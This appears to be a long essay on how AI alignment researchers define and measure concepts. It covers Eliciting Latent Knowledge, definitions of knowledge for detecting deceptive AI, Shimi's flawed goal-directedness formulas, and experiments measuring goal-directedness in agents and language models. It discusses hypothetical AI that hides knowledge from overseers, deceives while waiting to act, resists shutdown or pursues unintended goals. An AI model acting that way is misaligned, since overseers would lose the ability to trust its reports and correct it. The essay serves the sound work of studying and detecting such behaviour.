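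The stories used as counterexamples also need checking. Christiano describes an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads its predictions from the simulated computers, without representing anything in terms that people understand. This is impossible, because the simulation would have to include, in full detail, the computer that runs it. He withdrew the story, then found a milder version that raises the original problem again, in which the AI's concepts are only unfamiliar. Skipping the check would have led a breaker to reject the method for a bad reason, and a builder would have stopped worrying too early if nobody had looked for the milder version.

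Later that year Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report that presents the method as a dialogue between a Builder, who makes proposals, and a Breaker, who tries to defeat them. Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, praised the presentation. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), he says the method is to some extent just the ordinary method of philosophy, and he prefers to treat it as a cooperative game because both players want the same thing.

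The report's main example is a vault that protects a diamond. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. The network might represent this internally even though the video it predicts shows the diamond in place. The aim is to train a second part, the reporter, to use the network's internal representations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

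People can train the reporter only on cases where they can check the answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on those cases. One translates what the network knows into plain answers. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers accordingly. They disagree only when the video is misleading, which is when people need the reporter. The Builder might propose favouring simpler reporters, in the hope that translation is simpler than imitating a person. The Breaker then describes a network whose picture of the world is so complicated and foreign that imitating the person is simpler than translating. Christiano, Cotra and Xu went through a series of such exchanges and did not find a proposal that survived every counterexample.

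Nobody needs a theory of knowledge to recognise when a reporter has failed. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and the network's calculations represent the theft, but the reporter says that the diamond is in the vault. Anyone would call that a failure. Flint's counterexamples required a judgement about whether the concept of knowledge applies to a rock or a sunken chart, whereas the Breaker only has to describe a bad outcome that everyone recognises.

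This postpones part of Flint's question. In an imaginary case, the Breaker can stipulate that the network represents the theft, for instance by supposing that one of its internal variables stands for the diamond's location. With a real trained network, somebody would have to find out whether it represents the theft. If a reporter gives a wrong answer, it might be failing to report what the network knows, or it might be accurately reporting that the network doesn't know. Telling the two apart takes at least a rough criterion for when information inside a network counts as knowledge.

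### When people disagree about a case

A counterexample refutes a definition only for people who agree that the definition gets the case wrong. One reader of Flint disagreed about the rock, and argued that all four counterexamples describe real forms of knowledge. Another asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. The first answered that an object can lack knowledge of a particular fact if it has no connection with that fact. This position is consistent, and more examples like the rock would not refute it.

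Flint conceded that he might be stretching the ordinary word "knowledge", but said he wanted to know what an AI is in a position to act on. A definition by which everything nearby knows about human psychology doesn't help him with that. He gave a similar answer to a reader who found nothing odd in saying that the ship's crew merely acquired information and lost it. If his vacuum is building a model of human psychology, Flint replied, he is concerned whether or not it ever acts on the model. An AI that is waiting for the right moment to deceive people also has information it hasn't used yet, like the crew with their chart. The ship example therefore matters for his purpose, even to someone who doesn't share his intuition about the word.

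By the same standard, Gettier's cases matter less here than their fame suggests. The reader who proposed measuring program length noticed that her formula counts lucky guesses as knowledge. If somebody puts a dot on a map at random and happens to mark the right spot, the map counts as containing knowledge of that spot. Gettier's Smith was also right by luck, and nearly everyone agrees that he didn't know. But a machine with an accurate map of a building can find its way around whether it surveyed the building or guessed. A warning system should therefore include lucky maps, although an account of the English word "know" should exclude them.

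Surviving every known case is a weaker test of a definition than it may seem. Someone could take mutual information and add that rocks, computer cases and data recorders don't count. This definition would agree with the first three of Flint's verdicts but would not help us judge the next strange object. Builders who repair a definition after each objection are under some pressure to do the same thing less obviously, since they choose each change knowing which cases it has to satisfy. A new case, preferably from someone who did not help with the repairs, is a better test than the old ones. Christiano does not expect a proof of safety even if his own approach succeeds. At best, he hopes for convincing arguments and some years in which people try to find a failure story and can't, followed by a lot of practical work that may still reveal unforeseen failures.

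The rock is another false positive for mutual information, but as with the secret messages, the measure is still useful for ruling knowledge out. An engineer who keeps a vacuum's sensors from picking up anything about people can be fairly sure that it won't build a model of their psychology from experience. The measure can't be used to detect such a model, because furniture also carries information about people. It also can't rule out a model that the manufacturer installed, unless the engineer counts the manufacturer as a source of information too.

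Flint admitted that his search was so closely tied to the problem of deceptive AI that any definition he found might not be useful for other purposes. This narrow focus made his counterexamples easier to judge.

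## A researcher's report of his own mistake: the case of goal-directedness

Flint chose a use-case before he looked for a definition. Adam Shimi, who was trying to define goal-directedness in 2021, at first argued that he didn't need a use-case, and later explained publicly why he had been wrong. Roughly, a system is goal-directed to the degree that it works towards a goal. The concept matters because many arguments that AI is dangerous rely on it, including the one about convergent instrumental goals. Shimi took up the subject after reading a series of essays by Rohin Shah, who argued in 2018 that the most obvious mathematical definition was useless.

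### A definition that excludes nothing

On the obvious definition, a system has a goal if it behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. Decision theory makes this definition appealing. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one she prefers. She starts with an apple, pays to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple, and is back where she began but three pennies poorer. Theorems show that people who avoid this and similar mistakes act as if they were maximising expected utility. A very capable AI would presumably avoid them too, so it seems to follow that it would have goals.

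The last step fails because every system maximises some utility function. If every state of the world is worth 5, all policies get the same total, so even a robot whose motors run on random numbers is optimal. Excluding constant functions doesn't help. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, following Shah, that for any history of behaviour, some utility function ranks that history above all others. For a robot that only twitches, the function could assign 1 to each twitch and 0 to anything else. The robot maximises that function perfectly, although nobody would say it is trying to achieve anything.

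The general construction awards 1 whenever the agent does what its policy prescribes. A researcher who had published an earlier version pointed out that this needs a small repair. Suppose the policy is to walk into a shredder. If the agent walks in, it earns 1 and then nothing more. If it steps aside, it earns 0 for that step but could then earn 1 on each of the next hundred steps by following its policy. To make walking in the best choice, the function has to award nothing after the agent first departs from the policy.

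One could say that goals concern how the world turns out, and attach utility only to states of the world. This excludes some behaviour, but it also excludes some things that people want. Suppose a robot can walk between three rooms or stand still, and it walks round them forever. If room A is worth at least as much as the others, standing still in A gives at least as much utility at every step as circling does. Circling is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are worth the same, which again makes the utility function constant. But a person may want to win a race fairly, and whether they did depends on how they ran it as well as on who has the medal at the end.

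Shah also asked why anyone should assume that an AI has preferences about states. A defender of the original argument replied that training gives a reason to, because algorithms that grade results will give an AI low grades for running in circles. Another participant agreed that this is a perfectly good reason, but said it comes from a fact about training rather than from the theorems.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah and argues that there is at least a pressure towards goal-directedness. One reader replied that a better argument for AI systems becoming utility maximisers would not help, since every agent already counts as a utility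 maximiser.

*When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* helps explain what went wrong. The definitions x = y − 1 and y = x/2 are circular, but together they give x = −2 and y = −1. The definitions x = y − 1 and y = x + 1 are also circular, but they are the same equation rearranged, so x could be any number. Similarly, "the system does whatever maximises its utility" and "its utility is whatever the system's behaviour maximises" repeat each other, so together they put no limit on what the system does.

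### Shimi's four numbers

Shimi originally planned to work both from philosophical intuitions about goals and from the arguments about AI risk that use the concept of goal-directedness. He gave up the second approach after looking at Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to improve itself. The only property of goal-directed systems he found the argument relying on was that they do what helps them reach their goals. That was what he was trying to define, so he concluded that the argument could not help him. A reader worried that testing against intuitions might rule out definitions that worked well for the arguments about risk. Shimi replied that he would accept a definition that didn't fit all the intuitions, but he still put the intuitions first.

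His formulas describe a system by everything it would do in a finite collection of small model worlds. A goal g picks out certain states in each world as the ones to reach. For every goal, he calculated four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Complexity is 1 − 1/K(g), where K(g) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal.
- Generalisation is how often the system reaches the goal from different starting points in different worlds, with a deduction if random moves would soon reach it too.
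- Efficiency compares the number of steps that the best policy would need with the number that the system takes.
- Explainability is how well the system's choices match those of a policy trained to reach the goal.

Shimi took care to avoid an empty definition. He required the goal to have a shorter program than the system does, which excludes "reach whatever states this system reaches". The deduction for easy goals excludes the goal of being in any state at all.

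Explainability comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which is to treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour well. To turn this into a formula, Shimi trained an imaginary policy to reach the goal and let q(s, a) be the total reward it expects after taking action a in state s. If the system takes action a, its deviation at that step is

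(max q − q(s, a)) / max q,

where max q is the value of the best available action. Averaging this over a run gives the deviation from the goal, and a small average means that the goal explains the behaviour well. Shimi also measured how well a simple mechanical model predicted the same behaviour, for comparison.

The trained policy had to do n times better than random moves, but he wrote that he had no idea how to choose n. He also didn't yet know how to set the threshold for easy goals.

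Shimi first published the formulas as a definition. In a second version he kept most of them but called them sufficient statistics, and said he was no longer proposing a definition. In one respect this is a stronger claim, though it sounds more modest. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on a question. If someone tosses a bent coin a hundred times, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for how bent it is, because the order of the tosses adds no information about that. Shimi's new title therefore implied that nothing else about a system's behaviour could matter to how goal-directed it is.

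### A constant that should not matter

John Wentworth made this objection in the comments and added that the essay didn't even try to show such a thing. Shimi conceded that he could not show it. He still thought the claim was useful because it raised two definite questions, whether these properties were enough and whether his formulas captured them.

Wentworth answered the question about the formulas by examining the one for explainability. Adding the same amount to every value of q does not change the preferences q represents, so it should not affect how well the goal explains the behaviour, but it does change the formula's result.

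Shimi's reward was −1 for each step before reaching the goal. Suppose the best action has a value of −4, because four steps remain, and the system instead takes an action with a value of −5. The deviation is (−4 + 5)/(−4) = −0.25, which is lower than the zero the best action would score. With a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal, the two values become 6 and 5, and the deviation is about 0.17. With a bonus of 100, they become 96 and 95, and the deviation is about 0.01, even though the system has the same goal and makes the same one-step mistake in all three cases.

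Dividing by the gap between the best action and the worst would fix this, because adding a constant does not change that gap. But dividing by the gap between the best action and the average one would also fix it, and Shimi's reasons for the formula would not favour either. Wentworth asked similar questions about the rest of the formula, such as why it took averages and why it did not take the logarithm of q first. Wentworth took the number of reasonable alternatives as a sign that Shimi did not yet understand the concept.

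He concluded that the four numbers were proxies, like using the number of times a person presses an approval button to measure how good an AI's actions are. An optimiser could get a high explainability score by adding a large constant. In the example, the bonus of 100 makes a mistaken system look almost perfectly directed at its goal.

The two then talked privately, and Shimi wrote under his essay that he now agreed. He set out to find arguments that would leave only one possible formula. The exchange prompted Wentworth's essay on ad-hoc definitions.

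### Two traps

Shimi soon wrote about what he thought had led him astray. He had trained in theoretical computer science, where he could check a solution and be nearly certain that nobody would overturn it. But in conceptual work, an argument that had seemed clear would fail when a colleague questioned the meaning of a word. Writing a formula was a relief because he could then study its properties like any other mathematics.

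Shimi called one trap obsessive formalisation. A researcher rushes to a definition, becomes attached to it and studies it instead of the concept. Because she feels she is making progress, she doesn't check thoroughly whether the definition fits. She may also never ask what the applications require, a mistake he admitted making.

The other trap is to judge a definition by the standards of mathematics. Shimi faulted any model that lost a crucial detail of the concept, however elegant it was. A researcher who works only in Euclidean space gains little by extending her definition to every topological space. Difficult mathematics isn't a sign of quality either. Shimi thought that most successful formalisations in alignment needed only basic tools such as graphs and probability distributions. He named one possible exception, infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that uses measure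 theory and functional analysis. Advanced mathematics may still be useful for studying a definition once it exists, just as number theorists use complex analysis to prove simple statements about whole numbers.

His own mistake is good evidence for the danger of attachment. It is weaker evidence about elegance or generality, since his four numbers were neither elegant nor especially general. He thought excessive generality was rare in published work, and worried more that newcomers would believe they needed advanced mathematics before they could contribute.

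Shimi recommended several habits to counter the attachment. One is to distrust the feeling of certainty that a clean formula gives. Another is to hold a pre-mortem, imagining that the definition has already failed and looking for where it went wrong. He had recently tried this by searching for cases in which his formalisation barely distinguished a goal from its opposite.

An invented case shows how that search might work. A robot patrols a long corridor, turning round at each end. Wherever it starts, it will reach both ends, while random moves would take a long time to reach either, so it gets the same high generalisation score for "reach the east end" and "reach the west end". The score depends only on whether the robot ever arrives, not on whether it stays. Shimi had already asked what to do when two goals both score highly, and this case is a reason to examine how arrival affects the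 score.

Shimi also suggested putting off the mathematics. Scott Garrabrant had told him that he deliberately keeps ideas vague until they take a formal shape. Before formalising, a researcher can list clear examples and non-examples, or try to explain the concept without mathematics. Once she starts formalising, she can build several toy models that contradict one another, which makes it hard to accept any of them unthinkingly. Shimi warned that researchers from philosophy and the social sciences might need the opposite advice, since many of them already distrust formal models and would benefit from trying some.

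### One use-case at a time

Wentworth advised starting with a single application and formalising the concept only for that purpose. The researcher works out what the application needs and which parts are hard, then tries what she has learned on another application. She looks for a definition that covers them all only after working through several. Wentworth doesn't usually expect to understand a concept with fewer than three use-cases, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. Two bearings can fix a point, and a third will show whether one of them was wrong. Wentworth chooses cases that differ as much as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon.

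Shimi adopted this approach in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, where he withdrew his argument against starting from applications. He wrote that ignoring applications had led him into tangents whose relevance he could not check. Three of the applications he then discussed show how such a check works.

One purpose of defining goal-directedness is to predict which systems might resist shutdown or gather resources. Shimi requires that any system with such tendencies count as highly goal-directed, though not every goal-directed system need have them. He proposes listing systems with and without each tendency, then looking for what the systems with it have in common. Omohundro's argument, in which Shimi had looked for a description of goal-directedness, is still useful because it indicates which systems the definition must include.

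This use-case does not rule out the utility-maximiser definition, because if every system is goal-directed, so is every system that resists shutdown. A researcher who considered only this use-case could accept an empty definition.

Another use is to describe systems that are competent but not perfect, which Turner's first theorems left out. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does not play optimally. Shimi worried that people who study only optimal policies could waste years on problems that arise only in systems nobody will build, and would notice too late any problem that arises before systems become optimal.

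This use-case shows a weakness in the four numbers. An average chess player who faces grandmasters almost never reaches checkmate, so she has a low generalisation score for the goal of winning, even though she may be trying as hard as they are. She could still get some credit for explainability, because the policy used for comparison does not have to be optimal. Shimi concluded that goal-directedness has more to do with really trying to achieve a goal than with achieving it. But the definition still has to exclude some policies, or it becomes useless again.

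The remaining use is to inspect a trained network for a goal that nobody intended. Researchers call a trained system a mesa-optimiser if it searches for ways to achieve some objective. Shimi suspected that this category was too narrow, because a system might be dangerous without an explicit goal or an internal search. He wanted a definition under which every goal-directed system would raise the same concerns as a mesa-optimiser. The utility-maximiser definition fails this test because the twitching robot satisfies it.

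An inspector also has to be able to apply the definition. Suppose that in every training world the exit is a green door. "Reach the exit" and "reach something green" then get the same generalisation score in those worlds. The four numbers could separate them, but only if the inspector knew what the network would do in worlds where the exit is another colour. Shimi wrote in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* that checking a real system would probably require knowledge of its internal structure. He still thought that researchers first needed to know what range of behaviour they were looking for. (Numerical measures have since appeared, including one by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.)

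A reader asked how behaviour could show whether a system is goal-directed if the system can temporarily imitate any behaviour to deceive people. Shimi replied that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. That answer is reasonable for a definition based on everything a system will ever do, but it doesn't much help someone deciding whether to release the system now.

To meet the requirements from both shutdown and inspection, the definition must include every system that might resist shutdown, and only systems that raise the concerns about mesa-optimisers. Neither boundary is exact enough for a squeezing argument like Kreisel's, so many definitions could still fit between them.

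Shimi's fourth case was systems that choose whichever action their overseer would approve of most. Paul Christiano and Shah had both suggested that such systems are less goal-directed than pure maximisers, and Shimi wanted his definition to give the same result. But he admitted that he had not found a convincing explanation of why they would be less goal-directed. If he required the definition to give this result, he could not then use the result as evidence that Christiano and Shah were right.

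The use-cases might also fail to converge on a single definition. One commenter thought that agency has no formal definition, any more than "table" or "democracy" does, and that it is better to treat it as a loose cluster of traits and study the traits separately. A researcher following Wentworth's procedure would then have no unifying definition, but she would still have a useful one for each problem.

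### Whether formal work can come too early

Another commenter defended formalisation. He argued that someone who really understands a concept should be able to write it as mathematics with little further effort, so being unable to do so is a warning sign. He compared this to testing whether you understand a property by trying to write a program that has it, even if the program has no practical use. On this view, many formalisms that look premature are a normal part of research, because researchers write them to find out what they have not yet understood.

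Shimi agreed with almost all of this, but added that an idea, such as deception or convergent subgoals, can be useful before anyone understands it completely. People can discuss whether a system might deceive them, and plan for it, without a formula for deception. *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* similarly advises writers who are not doing mathematics to replace their definitions with a few examples. It adds that choosing the right mathematical definition often takes some conceptual work first.

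The commenter argues that someone who understands a concept can write a formula for it. It doesn't follow that someone with a formula understands the concept. Shimi had four formulas and still did not know what goal-directedness was. But his case also supports the commenter. If he had written only that a goal should explain a system's behaviour well, Wentworth could not have shown that the score changes when someone adds a constant. The exact formula made the mistake easy to find once Shimi showed it to someone who was not attached to it.

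Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, has described how borrowed mathematics helped him find a new idea. He wanted to know how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen. He knew of a method that works like a prediction market, where people bet on future events, to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. This led him to the economics of such markets, where he found a paper on how to get predictions and recommendations from experts. He could not use the paper's method for his agent because it required some random choices, but he liked its formal framework and tried to adapt it. With Vincent Conitzer, he arrived at decision auctions, in which, roughly, advisers compete to choose the action and the winner gains or loses depending on the result. He, Conitzer and Abram Demski later connected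 these auctions to a theory of rational agents with limited computing power.

Oesterheld said it is much easier to think about something with a concrete formal structure than to wonder vaguely how an agent might behave. But he began with a definite use-case rather than a loose word to formalise, so he could see exactly where the existing method failed.

Two of his other ideas came about differently. One was surrogate goals, a way for an AI to change its own values so that it bargains better without harming the other side. He found it in conversation, after the equivalent of six months' full-time work on bargaining in which he often went over the same informal arguments, and worked on the general mathematical principle afterwards. The other idea, about cooperation between distant agents who reason alike, occurred to him within about a day of a phone call. The paper took two years, and he thinks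 in hindsight that he spent too much of that time on technical side questions. He has also warned that researchers can waste a lot of time on irrelevant technical questions. His experience therefore gives some support both to Shimi's advice to delay formal work and to the case for starting with a formal structure.

Recollections like these can show that a way of working is possible. Oesterheld found one idea with the help of a ready-made formalism and two without. But his interviewer described the steps leading to decision auctions as highly idealised, and people are more likely to ask researchers about a successful idea than about two years spent finding nothing. Nobody has counted how many people borrowed a formalism, or kept their ideas vague for years, and found nothing.

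Shimi's account is stronger evidence that he made a mistake than of why he made it. Anyone can still check his formula and read the exchange with Wentworth, but his explanation rests on his own view of his motives. Because the concept is difficult, he might have published a flawed formula even if he had felt no attachment to it. He also did not report a finished definition of goal-directedness that came from his remedies, so his account cannot show that they work. To test them, someone would have to compare researchers who begin with use-cases to others who begin with formulas, and have people outside both groups judge their definitions.

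## Experiments that measure goal-directedness

Wentworth found the fault in Shimi's formula with algebra alone. Researchers have since applied numerical measures of goal-directedness to simulated agents and language models, so they can now also check these measures against behaviour. But an experiment will produce a number even if the measure has little to do with the concept it is named after. If a school measured "motivation" by how long pupils stay after lessons, for example, the results might mostly reflect which pupils have a bus to catch.

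### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it claims to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this idea from the social sciences to computer systems that are supposed to be fair. They divide it into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises. Some are matters of judgement, such as whether the measure looks plausible and whether there is a coherent understanding of the concept. Three others lend themselves to tests with data:

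- Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other measures of the same concept. The school's figures should roughly match teachers' opinions of who is motivated.
- Discriminant validity means that the measure does not just capture something else, such as ability or the bus timetable.
- Predictive validity means that the measure predicts other things connected with the concept, such as who will finish a voluntary project.

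Benchmarks for language models raise the same problem, because a high score on a test of "reasoning" is informative only if the test requires reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. It warns that a weak link between a test's tasks and the ability it is named after can mislead researchers and policymakers. It concludes that benchmark designers need better practices and reporting standards, and supplies a checklist. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant tests to examine 56 benchmarks.

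The discriminant test is the hardest for measures of goal-directedness to pass, because more capable systems reach more goals. A measure that counts successes may therefore be measuring capability instead.

### Agents, devices and adaptation

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which of two kinds of description better predicts what a system does. A device description lists reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The two kinds start with equal probability, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities as the system acts. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A device description of AlphaGo's neural network is an enormous list of numbers, while "it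 wants to win at Go" is short.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons, its possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was hundreds of millions of times more probable than the agent description. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 900 times more probable. The agent description was also about 100,000 times more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. After a hundred random moves, the device description had a probability of 92 per cent.

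On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If the observer assumes that agents never change goals, this path favours the device description by about a trillion to one. If the observer assumes that agents occasionally change goals, it favours the agent description by hundreds of trillions to one. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions about agents, and they call the probability subjective.

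*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that adapts when its actions come to have different consequences. Suppose one of four buttons pays out. A machine that has jammed on that button will keep pressing it after the payout moves to another button, but an agent that wants the payout will switch once it has had a chance to discover the change. An observer could not tell the two apart from recordings made before the payout moved.

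MacDermott and colleagues, who include two of Kenton's co-authors, object that this test depends on how someone draws the causal diagram. The modeller has to label some variables as "mechanisms", which determine how the other variables behave. In an example with a mouse and some cheese, the test finds an agent only if the diagram has these labels, although the situation is essentially the same with or without them. The test also gives only a yes or a no, whereas MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure degrees of goal-directedness.

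### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is another attempt to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a formula. To calculate it, a researcher:

1. chooses a utility function that the system might be maximising;
2. finds, for each average utility a system could achieve, the most random behaviour that achieves it;
3. picks whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system really does;
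4. measures how much better it predicts than the assumption that all actions are equally likely.

The second step requires no assumptions about the system except how well it performs, so the measure can cover mediocre agents as well as perfect ones.

Take the machine with four buttons, and let the paying button be worth 1 and the others 0. If a system presses the paying button with probability p, its average utility is p. The most random behaviour with an average utility of u presses the paying button with probability u and each of the others with probability (1 − u)/3. This predicts the system best when u equals p, so in bits the score is

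MEG = 2 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/3).

The 2 is log₂ 4, because there are four buttons. A system that always presses the rewarded button scores 2 bits, and one that presses all four equally often scores 0. One that presses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 2 − 0.360 − 0.997, or about 0.64 bits.

Adding a constant to every utility leaves MEG unchanged, so it avoids the fault that Wentworth found in Shimi's formula. Multiplying every utility by the same number also leaves it unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues show that a measure lacks this second property if it simply puts the utilities into an older model of noisy choice. A mouse that always goes to the cheese would then count as more goal-directed if someone doubled all the utilities.

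*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that its score, MEG, is lowest for random behaviour, highest for uniquely optimal behaviour, and zero if the system cannot affect the utility. The square of MEG has these properties too, so they don't single out the formula. A better reason for using the logarithm is that the score then measures the evidence that the behaviour comes from pursuing the goal rather than from chance, and evidence from separate choices can be added.

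A system that never presses the paying button has p = 0 and scores 2 − log₂ 3, or about 0.415 bits, the same as a system that presses it 61 per cent of the time. With only two buttons, a system that always chooses the wrong one scores 1 bit, the same as one that always chooses the right one. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be accidental, and consistent failure is not accidental. They mention that the score could be made negative when a system does worse than chance, but they leave this out for simplicity. An inspector would need the sign, because if the utility function rewards leaving people in control, a high score without it could belong to a system that protects their control or to one that always removes it.

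Researchers often don't know which utility function to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of functions and keep the highest score. If the class includes every function of the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably, including the jammed machine, gets the maximum score, and the definition is as empty as the one Shah criticised. To avoid this, they have the researcher choose other variables for the utility functions to depend on. For example, a researcher investigating whether a content recommender is trying to influence its users would use functions of the users' preferences.

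The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach another without stepping off a cliff that runs along the edge between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the drop. The first experiment varied how often the agent moved at random. The goal-directedness score for the game's own reward was 2.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) when one move in ten was random, and 0.2 nats when one in two was. For the best-fitting utility function, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9 nats.

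The second experiment used agents that played optimally, and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The game's reward scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with goals of one, two, three and four squares. A larger goal is generally easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The search for a best-fitting function gave scores between 32 and 36 for all four sizes. This was because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better. For the single square the search found only 34.3, although the best-fitting function should score at least the real reward's 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

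A little randomness sharply lowered the score for the real reward, probably because in MEG's models serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas these agents were as likely to make a random move near the cliff as anywhere else. This matters for Shimi's use-case of competent but imperfect systems, which may score low only because their mistakes differ from those in MEG's models.

### Effort relative to ability

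Neither experiment separates wanting to reach a goal from being able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to do so by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

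The measure equals 1 when a system does as well as its abilities allow and 0 when it does no better than chance. Shimi's average chess player, who loses to every grandmaster, could therefore score 1.

The difficulty is finding out what full use of a model's capabilities would achieve. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and simulated how well it would do if it performed every part equally well within the whole task. All the tasks involved three to five toy blocks:

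- Information Gathering asks for the tallest possible tower of two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent.
- Cognitive Effort gives the heights and asks for a way to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and Execute also requires building the two towers, while a fifth of the model's actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it.
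- The Combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built its towers without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed.

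Everitt and colleagues ran several of the tests that construct validity calls for. To check that they were not just measuring ability, they compared goal-directedness scores with performance and found only a weak relation. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers when that was all it had to do, but no better than other models at Plan and Execute, so it received a lower score. They also tested whether models do worse on larger tasks only because the conversation is longer. When they led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task.

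The evidence of agreement with other measures is more mixed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues compared this order with how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, and the two matched except for the Gemini models, which were three of the eight. The order also matched the median number of measurements a model took when estimating one block's height, with one exception, but the mean showed much less of a trend. They preferred the median because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, which is a sensible reason, but the agreement partly depends on using the median.

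We don't yet know whether the score predicts anything outside the world of blocks. Everitt and colleagues say that testing this would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They left out reasoning models because these kept making up the environment's replies, so the results provide little evidence about systems that reason at length before acting. They also point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may then be trying to be brief, and its low score would reflect a second goal rather than a lack of goals.

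### One name, different rankings

The button machine shows how far two of these measures can disagree. Suppose a careless system presses the paying button 70 per cent of the time but could press it every time. A clumsy system presses it 40 per cent of the time, which is the best it can do. A contrary system could press it every time but never does. Pressing buttons at random would hit the paying one 25 per cent of the time.

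| System | Presses the paying button | Could press it | MEG in bits (MacDermott and colleagues) | Use of capabilities (Everitt and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 70% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Clumsy | 40% | 40% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Contrary | 0% | 100% | 0.42 | −0.33 |

MEG ranks the careless system first and the clumsy one last, while the other measure ranks the clumsy system first and the contrary one last. Both calculations are correct, and both results are called "goal-directedness". The table doesn't show which of the three systems Kenton and colleagues would call agents, because that depends on what each system would do if someone rewired the buttons.

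The measures suit different purposes. A company that wants to know whether a model uses its abilities on the tasks it is given should use Everitt and colleagues' score, which concerns only the goal in the prompt. An inspector looking for a goal that nobody assigned needs something like MEG, provided she can guess what the goal might be about. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain nearer events, it must appear at least as directed towards those events as towards the outcome. The inspector can therefore look for signs of a goal in how the system affects tomorrow's events, even if the goal lies years ahead.

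Kenton and colleagues' test suits a designer who wants to know whether a system would respond to a change in incentives, such as a new reward for shutting down. Orseau and colleagues' comparison needs the least access to the system, since it works from recorded behaviour and a list of possible goals. However, the observer has to supply the list and assumptions about how agents behave.

### Whether there is anything to measure

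Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes only how well a system fits the framework someone has chosen for it. The two verdicts on the triangle that changed direction support this view.

Several of their examples apply MEG to the mouse. If there is no cheese in the maze, the mouse can't affect whether it gets any, so every mouse scores zero, however much it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues would answer that MEG measures evidence of goals, and that a mouse can have a goal without showing evidence of it. If there are two mice, one that walks away from the cheese may have lost the scent or may be bluffing the other. To tell which, a researcher has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

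A deeper problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. This problem came up in CliffWorld, where an agent rewarded for reaching any of four squares looked more like one that wanted only the nearest ones. How much this matters depends on what the measurement is for. Someone checking whether a recommender manipulates its users does not need to decide whether it wants to change their opinions slightly or a lot.

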